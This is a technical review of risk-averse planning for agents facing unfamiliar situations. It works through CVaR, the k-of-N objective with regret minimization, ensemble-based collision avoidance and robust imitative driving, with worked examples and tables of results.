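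Whether the robot enters lava is an incomplete measure of success, since a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. This assumption would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell. The experiment simulated the designer, using a simple model of her errors. The planning required for the inference would be slow in a complex environment.

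### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Maximizing the worst-case reward is only one possible objective. Suppose an agent has five equally plausible reward models for an unfamiliar situation. They score a guess at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, and all five score "ask for help" at 0.25.

The average score of guessing is 0.36, so an agent that maximises the average will guess. Planning for the average gives the same result as planning with a single averaged model, so disagreement between the models does not affect the choice.

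The *worst case* for guessing is 0, so an agent that maximises the worst case will ask for help. This objective does not depend on how likely the worst case is, so one absurd model among a thousand could determine what the agent does.

A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance of the five scores for guessing is about 0.16, so with a multiplier of 1, guessing is worth about 0.20 and the agent asks for help. But variance also includes outcomes that are better than average. Suppose one action earns 0 or 10, depending on which of two equally plausible models is right, and another certainly earns −1. The first has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so its penalised score is −20 and the agent chooses the certain loss, even though the first action is better under both models.

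*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) avoids this mistake by averaging over only the worst fraction α of cases. Guessing scores 0 at α = 40%, which is the average of its two worst models, and 0.30 at α = 90%. In this example the agent asks for help whenever α is below about 83%. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) uses α in the same way for agents that cannot fully observe their situation. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary planning, and smaller values make the agent more conservative.

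Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, introduce the *k-of-N objective*. The agent draws N models from its belief, finds the k under which its policy does worst, and averages the policy's value over those k. The score of the policy is the average result over many such draws. If a draw of five happens to contain each of the five models once, the two worst both score guessing at 0. Other draws contain some models twice and others not at all, which gives these averages:

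| k and N | Average score of guessing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.360 | guess |
| 9 of 10 | 0.302 | guess |
| 4 of 5 | 0.247 | ask for help |
| 1 of 2 | 0.152 | ask for help |
| 2 of 5 | 0.055 | ask for help |
| 1 of 5 | 0.015 | ask for help |

The objective is the plain average when k equals N, and it is close to the worst case when k is 1 and N is large. Between these extremes, the degree of caution depends mainly on the ratio k/N, and for large N the objective approaches CVaR at α = k/N.

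N still matters when the ratio k/N is fixed. Chen and Bowling compared 1-of-5 with 10-of-50 on a simplified insulin-dosing task with three meals a day, and evaluated the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models of a patient. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better in the worst 20% of models but worse in the favourable ones.

Chen and Bowling show that a k-of-N policy can also be approximated efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain. Mohammedalamen and colleagues do this with a version of counterfactual regret minimization and a belief learned by an ensemble. By contrast, maximising the value at a single percentile, such as the 10th, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

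All these objectives except the average depend on the zero point of each model's reward scale. Suppose we add 1 to every reward under the two models that score guessing at 0. Guessing now scores 1 under both and asking for help scores 1.25, so the ranking of the two actions under each model is unchanged. The two worst scores for guessing are now 0.1 and 0.8, which average 0.45, while the two worst for help are still 0.25, so the agent that averages each action's two worst scores now guesses.

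When an agent learns from numerical rewards, the data fix the zero point of the reward scale. In inverse reward design the zero is not fixed, because the evidence concerns only which behaviour is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare each route with a reference that has a value of zero under every model. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using typical training behaviour as the reference worked best in their preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. Choosing a reference amounts to choosing a safe default, so the designer still has to supply some knowledge about safety.

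### Worst models for a whole policy

An agent can look for the worst models once for its whole policy or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses gravel and then sand, both unfamiliar. One model predicts a penalty of 3 for gravel and 0 for sand, and another predicts the reverse. The total penalty is 3 under either model. If the agent takes the worst model at each step, it calculates a total of 6, which neither model predicts, and it will prefer a detour with a penalty of 4.

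Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) distinguish a static formulation of uncertainty, in which one unknown model applies throughout, from dynamic ones, which build the uncertainty into each step of planning. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a dynamic formulation that in effect draws a new model at every step. The static formulation describes most unfamiliar surfaces better, since gravel, for example, keeps the same properties throughout a drive, but dynamic formulations are easier to compute because the agent can plan one step at a time.

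The step-by-step version did substantially better in Lavaland, although it is more pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because they used a limited sample of weights. To find the worst case for a whole route, the sample must include one set of weights that is unfavourable for every terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step version can use a different set for each terrain.

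Choosing the worst models for a whole policy also allows the agent to hedge by acting at random. Suppose that at a fork, one model assigns a reward of 1 to going left and 0 to going right, and an equally plausible model assigns the reverse. Asking for help earns 0.25. Going left and going right both have a worst case of 0, so an agent that compares single actions will ask for help. But a policy that tosses a coin earns 0.5 on average under either model, which is more than asking for help earns.

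Chen and Bowling describe the k-of-N objective as a game against an adversary who picks the k worst of the N models. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not the result of the coin toss. If it could choose after seeing the action, the coin toss would be worth 0.

Whether this hedge is cautious depends on what the 0 represents. An average of 0.5 may be a sensible compromise if the 0 is a missed delivery, but if it is a crash, the agent crashes on half its drives under either model. The objective protects the agent against relying on the wrong model, but it still averages over chance within each model, including the agent's own random choices. A car may need a separate limit on the probability of a crash under every plausible model.

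### Beliefs that are uncertain in the wrong places

None of these objectives helps if every model makes the same mistake, such as treating snow as ordinary road. The objectives work only if the models disagree about the harmful option and agree that some alternative is acceptable.

In an experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, an agent learned to label handwritten digits and could also choose a help action that always earned a reward of about 0.25. When its reward models had trained on only 1% of the digit images, stronger risk aversion did not make it ask for help more often on unfamiliar images. The models had not seen enough examples to learn that the reward for help was small but consistent.

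Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of a better belief about the rewards with that of a more cautious objective in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They inferred rewards from five short expert demonstrations on each of 100 random 64-cell maps. They compared their own faster method, QVIRL, and an earlier fast method, AVRIL, against ValueWalk, a slow but accurate sampling method. The returns below are calculated with the true rewards and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The CVaR policies maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the belief.

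| | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Return, average objective | Return, CVaR objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

In this test, an accurate belief mattered much more than a cautious objective. AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow. The CVaR objective greatly improved its policies, but they remained far worse than QVIRL's under either objective. For the two well-calibrated methods, CVaR brought little benefit even in the worst 10% of cases, which it is meant to improve. ValueWalk's return in those cases rose from 59.9 to 62.1 and QVIRL's from 49.0 to 49.7, both within the margin of error.

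*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related bound on the loss from planning with an inaccurate belief about how actions change the state. The bound is proportional to the error in the belief times 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 100, so the guarantee is weak for an agent that plans far ahead unless its belief is very accurate.

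A reasonable belief can also make the agent avoid harmless things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, because the training environment contains no evidence about either. The maps used by Bajgar and colleagues show the same effect. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so an accurate belief had to allow for bad rewards in many of the others. The policy that was best under the true rewards did nothing to avoid the uncertain cells, so it scored only −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, and a cautious agent would have rejected it.

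The usual remedy is to collect more information about the uncertain outcomes. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends inverse reward design by asking the designer which of several reward functions works best on each new map. When successive groups of maps introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 updates to its belief to reach the best possible performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. A program that knew the true reward answered in place of a designer, and human designers would probably be slower and less consistent.

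Liampas's cautious robot took very safe routes that earned much less reward until its belief became accurate. Liampas calls the tendency to ignore routes that are both safe and rewarding "blindness to success". Of four cautious objectives, a variance penalty with a multiplier of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. In the example shown, the robot stayed near its starting point when the multiplier was 100 or when the objective used the worst case of 100 sampled reward functions.

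Asking for demonstrations helps only if the agent can tell what to ask about. When Bajgar and colleagues let each method choose the starting points for further demonstrations, QVIRL learned almost as well as ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. QVIRL can also learn from the raw images of two Atari games, which earlier Bayesian methods of this kind could not do. However, the comparison of average and CVaR policies covers only the small maps. In larger environments, QVIRL's belief is trained only where there are data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding data from places the expert did not visit, such as recordings of the agent's own attempts.

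## Learning caution with an ensemble and regret minimization

The k-of-N objective protects an agent only if the agent is uncertain where it should be. Mohammedalamen and colleagues build this belief from experience of familiar situations, without telling the agent which states or actions are safe. They train an ensemble of reward models, treat each model as a possible description of the true reward, and use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to find a policy that does well under the worst of them.

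The simplest task is digit labelling with a help action, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees one image and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9 and earn 1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, the help action, always earns 0.25 but brings no actual help. The agent isn't told what the actions mean and sees only their numbers and rewards. After learning from 60,000 digits, it is shown pictures of clothing or handwritten letters.

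An agent that follows a single network asks for help, the eleventh action, only if the network predicts less than 0.25 for all ten digits. On most pictures of clothing, the network happens to predict more than that for at least one digit, so the agent asked for help on fewer than 2% of them.

### From reward models to a policy

The researchers train an ensemble of 2,000 networks, each of which predicts the reward of every action for a given image. CFR then starts from a random policy and repeats four steps:

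1. Draw N networks from the ensemble.
2. Compute the current policy's value under each of them, and average the predictions of the k networks that give it the lowest value.
3. Subtract the policy's value under these averaged predictions from the value of each action. The difference is the action's regret.
4. Add each regret to a running total for that action. Then give each action a probability proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative.

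The rule in step 4 is *regret matching*. If no total is positive, every action usually gets the same probability. Each iteration uses N fresh networks, so 100 iterations with N = 20 use all 2,000.

In one example, the input is a picture of a boot, k = 2, N = 4, and there are three possible actions. The current policy gives each action a probability of one third.

| | Label "5" | Label "8" | Help | Value of policy |
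|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Network C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Network D | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Average of C and D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Regret | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 | |
| New probability | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | |

The policy does worst under C and D, so only their predictions count. The action "5" exceeds the policy's value by 0.05 and "help" exceeds it by 0.10, so "help" gets twice the probability of "5".

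In the next iteration, the two worst of four new networks might on average predict 0.05 for "5", 0.4 for "8" and 0.25 for help. The worst networks can give "8" a high value because the policy no longer chooses it. The new regrets are −0.13, +0.22 and +0.07, which bring the totals to −0.08, +0.07 and +0.17. The agent now labels the boot "8" with probability 29% and asks for help with probability 71%. As the draws continue, the totals for the digits rise and fall. Help earns 0.25 under every network, so its total grows whenever the policy's value is below 0.25.

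The paper's pseudocode adds only positive regrets to the totals, so negative regrets never reduce them. This differs from standard regret matching, which the experiments used, according to the appendix.

In a task with several steps, CFR keeps a separate set of totals for every state. An action's value includes the later rewards the agent would receive if it took that action once and then returned to its current policy. CFR updates every state in this way, evaluates the new policy and repeats. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that low regret at every decision point ensures low regret for the policy as a whole, even though the best action in one state depends on what the agent does in others.

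### Why the networks agree about help

The method works only if the networks agree about help even on pictures unlike any they have seen. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain in the 2021 preprint why they might. The last layer of a network computes the predicted reward of an action a from the features h(x) of the image x:

predicted reward = w_a · h(x) + b_a

The weights w_a make the prediction depend on the image, while b_a is the same for every image. The reward for choosing a digit is 1 on some images and 0 on others, so a network needs non-zero weights to predict it. The reward for asking for help is 0.25 on every training image, so a network can predict it with weights of zero and b_a = 0.25. If training favours small weights, all the networks end up close to this solution and predict about 0.25 for help on any image, including a boot. Their predictions for the digits still depend on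 the boot's features, which differ from one network to another.

Engineers usually make training favour small weights with a setting called weight decay. The journal version leaves out this explanation, and its appendix reports a weight decay of zero for the image tasks. Ordinary training may still favour small weights somewhat, but the method doesn't guarantee that the networks will agree about a constant reward.

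### Clothing and letters

The researchers tested the agent on whole sets of images and on single images. For a set, the algorithm computes one policy and picks the k networks under which that policy does worst on average over all the images. For a single image, it picks the networks that are worst for that image alone. The 1-of-20 agent, the most cautious in the experiment, asked for help on these shares of the images:

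| | Taken together | Taken singly |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |
| Familiar digits | 0.03% | 2.83% |

With single images, this agent asked for help on clothing 46 times as often as an agent that follows a single network, and on letters 69 times as often. Its rate of asking for help on familiar digits is below 2% in the paper's main text but 2.83% in the detailed results.

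An example shows why the rates for sets and single images differ so much. In this example, one network predicts a reward of 0.6 for the agent's best guess on a boot and 0 for its best guess on a sandal, and another network predicts the reverse. Guessing on both pictures averages 0.3 under either network, which is more than the 0.25 for asking for help, so an agent that looks for the worst network overall will guess. An agent that looks for the worst network separately for each picture expects 0 from guessing each time, so it asks for help twice. In a set of 10,000 pictures, each network's high and low predictions tend to cancel out, so even the lowest average among 20 networks may be only slightly below the others.

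The results for single images are probably the better guide to how a deployed agent would behave, since it would not have all its unfamiliar images in advance. But the agent would then also be more cautious with familiar images. The 10-of-10 agent, which averages ten networks, labels 99.39% of familiar digits correctly and gets 0.59% wrong. The 1-of-20 agent gets 0.30% wrong, but it asks for help about ten times for every error it avoids, and its average reward is 0.976, compared with 0.994 for the 10-of-10 agent.

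Most of the letters on which the 1-of-20 agent did not ask for help, such as *o*, *s*, *i*, *l*, *j* and *z*, look like digits. It labelled almost every *o* as 0. The networks agree about an *o* much as they agree about a 0, and they might similarly all treat snow as ordinary road.

The agent's caution also depends heavily on how much help is worth. These are the results of the 1-of-20 agent on familiar digits, taken singly:

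| Reward for help | Correct label | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.83% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 96.87% | 2.83% |
| 0.5 | 92.37% | 7.63% |

On novel images, cautious agents asked for help less often when asking earned a reward of 0.1, and almost every time when it earned 0.5. The agents ranked in the same order of caution at all three rewards. When the reward was 0.1, the 1-of-20 agent never asked for help on familiar digits and got 1.17% of them wrong, about twice as many as the 10-of-10 agent. The designer does not have to list any dangers, but the reward for help largely determines how often the agent asks for it.

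### Caution without a fixed safe action

An engineer could build the safe action into the first task, but the next task has ten actions, numbered 0 to 9, and no single safe one. Action a earns a + 1 if it matches the digit and −(a + 2)/9 if it does not. Choosing 9 therefore earns 10 if correct and loses 1.22 if wrong, while choosing 0 earns 1 if correct and loses 0.22 if wrong.

If the agent has no idea which digit it is looking at, every action has the same average reward:

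(1/10)(a + 1) − (9/10)(a + 2)/9 = −0.1

An agent that maximises average reward then has no reason to prefer any action, but choosing a low number has a better worst case. The agent has to learn this from rewards, since nothing else distinguishes choosing 0 from choosing 9.

On clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers on average than agents without a robust objective, and the 5-of-10 agent was in between. On letters taken together, the differences were smaller but the order was the same. The paper shows these results only in charts, without exact values. All the agents labelled nearly all the familiar digits correctly, according to the paper.

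A third task adds a help action to these ten and a signal that shows whether help is available. When help is available, asking for it gives a reward of 0.05, more than any wrong label gives but less than any correct one. When help is not available, asking gives a reward of -1.22, the same as the worst possible mistake, so the safest action now depends on the signal.

The robust agents learned this distinction. On novel images, they asked for help much more often than the other agents did when it was available. When help was unavailable, they never asked and chose low-numbered labels instead.

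This caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits. With images taken singly and no help available, the 1-of-20 agent labelled only 88.54% correctly, compared with 99.31% for 10-of-10. With help available, it labelled 84.13% correctly and asked for help on another 10.42%. A likely reason is that one network in 20 is enough to change the agent's choice. If that network predicts a low reward for the correct label on a 9, the agent may choose 0 instead and lose 0.22, when the correct label would have given a reward of 10. When the images were taken together, the 1-of-20 agent still labelled about 97.5% of familiar digits correctly, whether or not help was available.

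### How much training data caution needs

To test whether agents learn their caution, Mohammedalamen and colleagues returned to the first task and trained the networks on 1%, 10% or 100% of the digits. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that a network could not learn from a single example that help always earns about the same reward. They repeated the smaller sets more often, so each network processed six million examples in total.

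The more robust objective made no difference on novel images after training on 1% of the digits, but after training on 10% it made the agent ask for help more often, with a stronger effect than after training on the full set. For example, on images of the letter A taken one at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help about 30% of the time after training on 1% of the digits, 90% after training on 10% and 80% after training on all of them.

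The results on familiar digits, also taken singly, show what the agents did with these beliefs:

| Training images | 1-of-20: correct | 1-of-20: help | 1-of-20: wrong | 10-of-10: correct | 10-of-10: help | 10-of-10: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 86.96% | 5.80% | 7.24% | 96.11% | 0.29% | 3.60% |
| 6,000 | 88.78% | 9.08% | 2.14% | 98.68% | 0.11% | 1.21% |
| 60,000 | 96.61% | 2.47% | 0.92% | 99.37% | 0.02% | 0.61% |

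With 600 images, the cautious objective doubled the error rate. Some of the networks probably still predicted a low reward for asking for help, so asking looked risky too.

With 6,000 images, the networks seem to have agreed about the value of asking for help while still disagreeing about many digits, so the agent asked for help often. With 60,000, they agreed about most digits as well, and the agent asked less. It also asked slightly less often on the letter A, which is less desirable because neither training set contained letters. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier, where adding familiar training data made novel images harder to detect. Such an agent therefore needs enough data to learn which actions are reliable, but further data does not necessarily make it more cautious.

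### Driving on a road with unfamiliar obstacles

The last task requires the agent to plan ahead. It takes place on a small grid, with a two-lane road in the middle and a shoulder on either side. The agent can see two spaces ahead and drives a car that can travel up to three spaces per step. At each step, the agent accelerates, brakes, keeps its speed or changes lanes to the left or right. It can change lanes only while the car is moving, and doing so reduces the car's forward movement by one space.

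The car receives a reward of 1 for every space it moves forward and loses 2 for every space it covers off the road. If it hits an obstacle, it loses twice its current speed. The drive never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

In the familiar version, obstacles appear only on the shoulders. In the novel version, they can also appear in the lanes. The researchers train the reward models on every possible transition in the familiar version, so the models have complete data about that version but none about obstacles in the lanes.

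Agents without a robust objective almost always drove at full speed in the novel version, as they did in the familiar one. Agents with more robust policies drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often, and were travelling more slowly when they did hit one. The paper reports these results only in charts.

Robust policies slow down because the reward models make different predictions about obstacles in the lanes. Only some models carry over the penalty from obstacles on the shoulder. Suppose a quarter of them do, and a collision on the next step is unavoidable. A car at speed v earns v for moving forward, so models without the penalty predict a reward of v. The others subtract a penalty of 2v and predict −v. The average prediction is v/2, so an agent that maximises the average prefers speed 3 to speed 1. The models with the penalty predict −3 at speed 3 and −1 at speed 1, so an agent that plans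 for those models slows down.

Slower driving also makes collisions easier to avoid. At full speed, the car can enter a space that was still out of sight when the agent chose its action. At a speed of two or less, the agent can see every space the car is about to cross, as long as the car stays in its lane.

CFR computes the policy using the novel road's transition probabilities, so the policy accounts for where obstacles can appear and how likely they are before the agent encounters one. Only the penalty for hitting an obstacle is uncertain. A real car on its first snowy road would not have these probabilities.

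The results also do not show whether the robust policies drove too slowly, because no score weighs lost distance against avoided collisions on the novel road. A useful comparison would be a car that drives more slowly everywhere, regardless of uncertainty. Wintel and colleagues included this comparison in their tests of uncertainty-based braking.

### Guarantees for tasks without an end

The original proofs for CFR cover games that end after a limited number of moves, and they treat every history of moves as a separate decision point. With five actions, there are almost ten million possible histories of ten moves. Chen and Bowling showed that an agent can use combinations of state and time step instead of full histories if it knows how its actions change the state. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extend this result to tasks without an end, using the states alone.

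Their argument starts from a known result about how the values of two policies differ. Let v_s(π; r) be the value of following policy π from state s under reward function r, and let q_s(a, π; r) be the value of taking action a first and then following π. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between the two:

ρ_s(a, π; r) = q_s(a, π; r) − v_s(π; r)

This is the regret that CFR computes for each action. For any rival policy π′,

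v_s(π′; r) − v_s(π; r) = E[ρ_S(A, π; r)] / (1 − γ)

S stands for the states the rival visits, with later visits weighted less, and A for the actions it takes there. If no action in any state has a large advantage over π, no rival can be much better than π overall. The division by 1 − γ accounts for small advantages that add up over a long task.

Over T iterations, CFR faces reward functions r₁, …, r_T and produces policies π₁, …, π_T. If the total regret of every action in every state is at most C_T, then for any fixed policy π

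Σ [v(π; r_t) − v(π_t; r_t)] ≤ C_T / (1 − γ)

Regret matching gives C_T = 2U√(|A|T), where U is the largest possible size of a reward and |A| is the number of actions. Total regret therefore grows with the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves the average regret.

The k-of-N version has to allow for chance as well, because each iteration draws only N networks. With a probability of at least 1 − p, the best of the T policies comes within ε of the best possible k-of-N score, where

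ε = C_T / ((1 − γ)T) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p) / T)

The C_T term is the error left over from learning, and the other term accounts for unlucky draws. If the agent instead picks one of the T policies at random, its score is within ε/q of the best score with probability at least (1 − p)(1 − q).

These bounds show that the method converges, but they guarantee very little about a run of 100 iterations. For a task with five actions, γ = 0.99, p = 5% and rewards between −1 and 1, ε is about 46, although the values of two policies can differ by at most 2. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about 21 million iterations and, at 20 new networks each, more than 400 million networks. The experiments also use the last policy of each run, whereas the bound covers only the best policy or a randomly chosen one. The better evidence that 100 iterations are enough is that the policies' values levelled off quickly in the experiments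 and differed little between runs.

The proofs require that only the rewards are uncertain, so that a policy reaches the same states with the same probabilities under every model. Averaging the k worst reward functions then gives another reward function for the same world, which CFR can handle like any other. If the models also disagree about whether braking works, the history is evidence about which model is right. According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, a sound algorithm would then apparently have to consider policies that depend on the entire history, which are very complex in most environments.

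### Cost, open choices and later work

Almost all the computation goes into the ensemble. For the driving task, each network took about 25 minutes to train on an ordinary processor, or 833 hours for all 2,000. A run of 100 CFR iterations then took about three minutes. Each image experiment needed about 50 hours on a graphics processor. Engineers often detect novelty with ensembles of five networks, which are 400 times smaller.

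CFR's share of the computation would grow quickly in a larger environment. The policy is *tabular*, meaning the program stores separate probabilities for every state, and each iteration computes the policy's exact value under all N reward models. This is possible on a small grid but not with camera images, since a car almost never sees exactly the same image twice. The researchers suggest two ways to reduce the computation. The program could record once per iteration how often the policy visits each state, then use these frequencies to quickly evaluate the policy under all N models. Neural networks could also replace the table, as they have in versions of CFR for large games, but they did not test this.

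The designer still chooses k and N, and the paper offers no method for doing so beyond noting that some applications call for more caution than others. The choice affects accuracy on familiar digits. In the task where help is only sometimes available, 5-of-10 labelled about 99% of familiar digits correctly with images taken one at a time, while 1-of-20 labelled fewer than 90% correctly. Engineers can measure this loss of accuracy before deployment because familiar situations have known rewards, but they can't measure the benefit of caution in the same way because the novel situations have no rewards.

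The experiments compare different values of k and N, and also compare these agents with ones that follow a single network. They do not test any other method for handling epistemic uncertainty, although the preprint names several that could replace k-of-N CFR. They therefore show that an ensemble combined with a robust objective can produce caution, but not that CFR is the best way to produce it. On the first task, a detector that triggers the help action whenever the networks disagree might work as well with much less computation.

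Mohammedalamen has since worked on *monitored MDPs*, a framework for settings in which rewards are not always observable. The train-and-deploy arrangement is an extreme case, since the agent sees no rewards once it is in use. He gave a talk on generalisation in monitored MDPs at the *AI Seminar* (2025) of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), which describes his doctoral research as a study of agents that act cautiously when feedback is "sparse or unavailable". Amii's *AI Trust & Safety* also lists him as a co-author of two papers from July 2026, *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* and *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*. Neither title suggests a larger version of the driving experiment.

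## Planning when models disagree about what will happen

The k-of-N version of CFR handles only unknown rewards, but on a car's first snowy road, it is also uncertain whether braking will prevent a collision. Several planners address this by training multiple predictive models and avoiding plans on which the models disagree.

### Slowing down where collisions are hard to predict

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles by trial and error has to hit some of them first. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted these early collisions to be slow enough to do no damage. They trained networks to predict collisions from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. Each network outputs a number f, and the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a collision probability.

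The researchers train each network on a different random resample of the robot's experience and also apply dropout, so f has an average and a spread. The planner then computes

P = L(average of f + λ₁ × standard deviation of f)

cost of a plan = task cost + P × λ₂ × speed²

The task cost measures how far the robot is from its target speed. The designer chooses λ₁, which sets how much disagreement raises the estimated probability of a collision, and λ₂, which sets the penalty for a collision. At every step, the planner compares a fixed set of plans, such as 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds. It carries out the first action of the plan with the lowest cost, then repeats the comparison.

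Suppose a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 2. The task cost is the shortfall from the target speed. The average of f is −3 at every speed in both a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar room, which alone would give a collision probability of about 5%. In the corridor, the standard deviation is 0.5, so P is L(−2), or 12%, and the speed with the lowest total cost is 1.6 metres per second. In the room, the standard deviation is 2, so P is L(1), or 73%, and the speed with the lowest total cost is only 0.34 metres per second.

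As the robot gathers experience in the room, the networks' predictions begin to agree. Once the standard deviation falls below about 0.66, the best speed is again 1.6 metres per second. If the penalty for a collision rose in proportion to speed rather than to the square of speed, the best choice in this example would always be either full speed or a standstill.

Kahn and colleagues use the spread of f, the networks' outputs before conversion to probabilities, because the probabilities can be close together even when the outputs differ widely. For example, if the outputs range from −14 to −6, every network gives a collision probability below 0.3%.

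In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second, guided by images of 16 by 16 pixels. When λ₁ was zero, it nearly reached the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Raising λ₁ made the collisions slower, but raising it too far also reduced the quadrotor's final performance. The researchers then replaced the uncertainty with a constant to test whether general pessimism would work as well. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 worsened performance without improving safety. A constant of 100 made training much safer but the robot much too slow. The benefit therefore seems to have come from slowing down where uncertainty was high.

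A real quadrotor then learned to fly around a single obstacle. It started with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted this as a collision. With λ₁ = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions than with λ₁ = 0, especially at high speed, but it learned more slowly and its final performance was still below its potential. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too high, or that the method may have settled on a poor strategy because it does not seek out better ones.

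Researchers trained a one-tenth-scale car to avoid obstacles at 1.2 metres per second, using about 15 minutes of driving. Accounting for uncertainty reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%. The trained car avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs whether or not it accounted for uncertainty. The researchers ran each version only twice, so the 13% reduction is weak evidence.

The robot kept learning in these places, so they became familiar. The researchers did not test a trained robot somewhere new with learning turned off. An agent with the same cost function that stopped learning once deployed would also slow down in an unfamiliar room, but it would never speed up again because its networks would keep disagreeing.

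### Choosing a path that every model accepts

Robust Imitative Planning, introduced in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020), does not require collisions or a reward function. It trains an ensemble of models on recordings of expert driving, and each model estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. The models therefore disagree about what an expert would do, and only indirectly about what would happen.

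For a scene x, model k assigns a probability density q_k(y | x) to each path y. It builds the path one position at a time, with a normal distribution for each new position that depends on the positions before it. The score of a path under the model is

score = log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y)

The second term is higher for paths that end near the goal. The planner combines the scores from all the models by taking either the lowest score (the *worst-case rule*) or the mean (the *average rule*). It then adjusts the path step by step to raise the combined score, and a simple controller turns the best path into steering, braking and acceleration.

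Suppose a car has learned to drive in a town without roundabouts and now reaches one. All three paths below end near the goal, so only the first term of the score differs. Higher scores are better, so −2 is better than −8.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −12 | −11 | −8 | −12 |
| Around the island at normal speed | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
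| Around the island slowly | −5 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

A car that relied on model 1 alone would drive across the island. The average rule picks the path around it at normal speed. The worst-case rule picks the slow path, which every model gives a middling score.

The average rule averages the logarithms of the densities, which makes it more cautious than averaging the densities themselves. A very low density from one model can outweigh a high density from another. Averaging the densities directly would give about 0.12, 0.09 and 0.01, and the car would drive across the island.

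### Results on unfamiliar roads

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of closed-loop tests in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained every system on recordings of the simulator's autopilot in a single town. The tests included roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles, none of which occur in that town. Tests of driving systems rarely include road layouts that are absent from the training data.

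The table compares the two rules with a planner that uses a single model of the same kind, and with an optimistic rule that takes each path's best score. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an infraction, such as a collision or traffic violation.

| | Single model | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns: success | 74.3% | 68.6% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
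| Hills: success | 70.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts: success | 20.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town: success | 47.1% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Unusual turns: infractions per km | 5.56 | 7.93 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| Hills: infractions per km | 6.87 | 5.49 | 0.26 | 1.83 |
| Roundabouts: infractions per km | 6.19 | 6.78 | 5.48 | 4.32 |
| Busy town: infractions per km | 8.47 | 3.74 | 5.86 | 3.17 |

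Both robust rules had higher success rates than the single model in all four settings. The gains were clearest on hills and roundabouts. On unusual turns, the standard errors were between 11 and 14 percentage points, so the differences may be noise. Many of the infraction rates are even less certain. Neither robust rule was clearly better than the other, perhaps because averaging logarithms is already cautious.

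Even with these gains, the car failed on more than half of its runs through roundabouts. Filos and colleagues report that the single-model planner and another system, Learning by Cheating, succeed almost 100% of the time on a standard CARLA test set in a new town with familiar kinds of road. But Learning by Cheating succeeded on 8% of the roundabout runs and none of the unusual turns.

Filos and colleagues also compared planned paths with recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-case rule's paths were on average 3.29 metres from the path actually driven, compared with 3.64 metres for the single model's. This was an open-loop test. Because they could not control how the organisers had divided the data, the results show that the method works on new examples of real traffic, but not necessarily on novel scenes.

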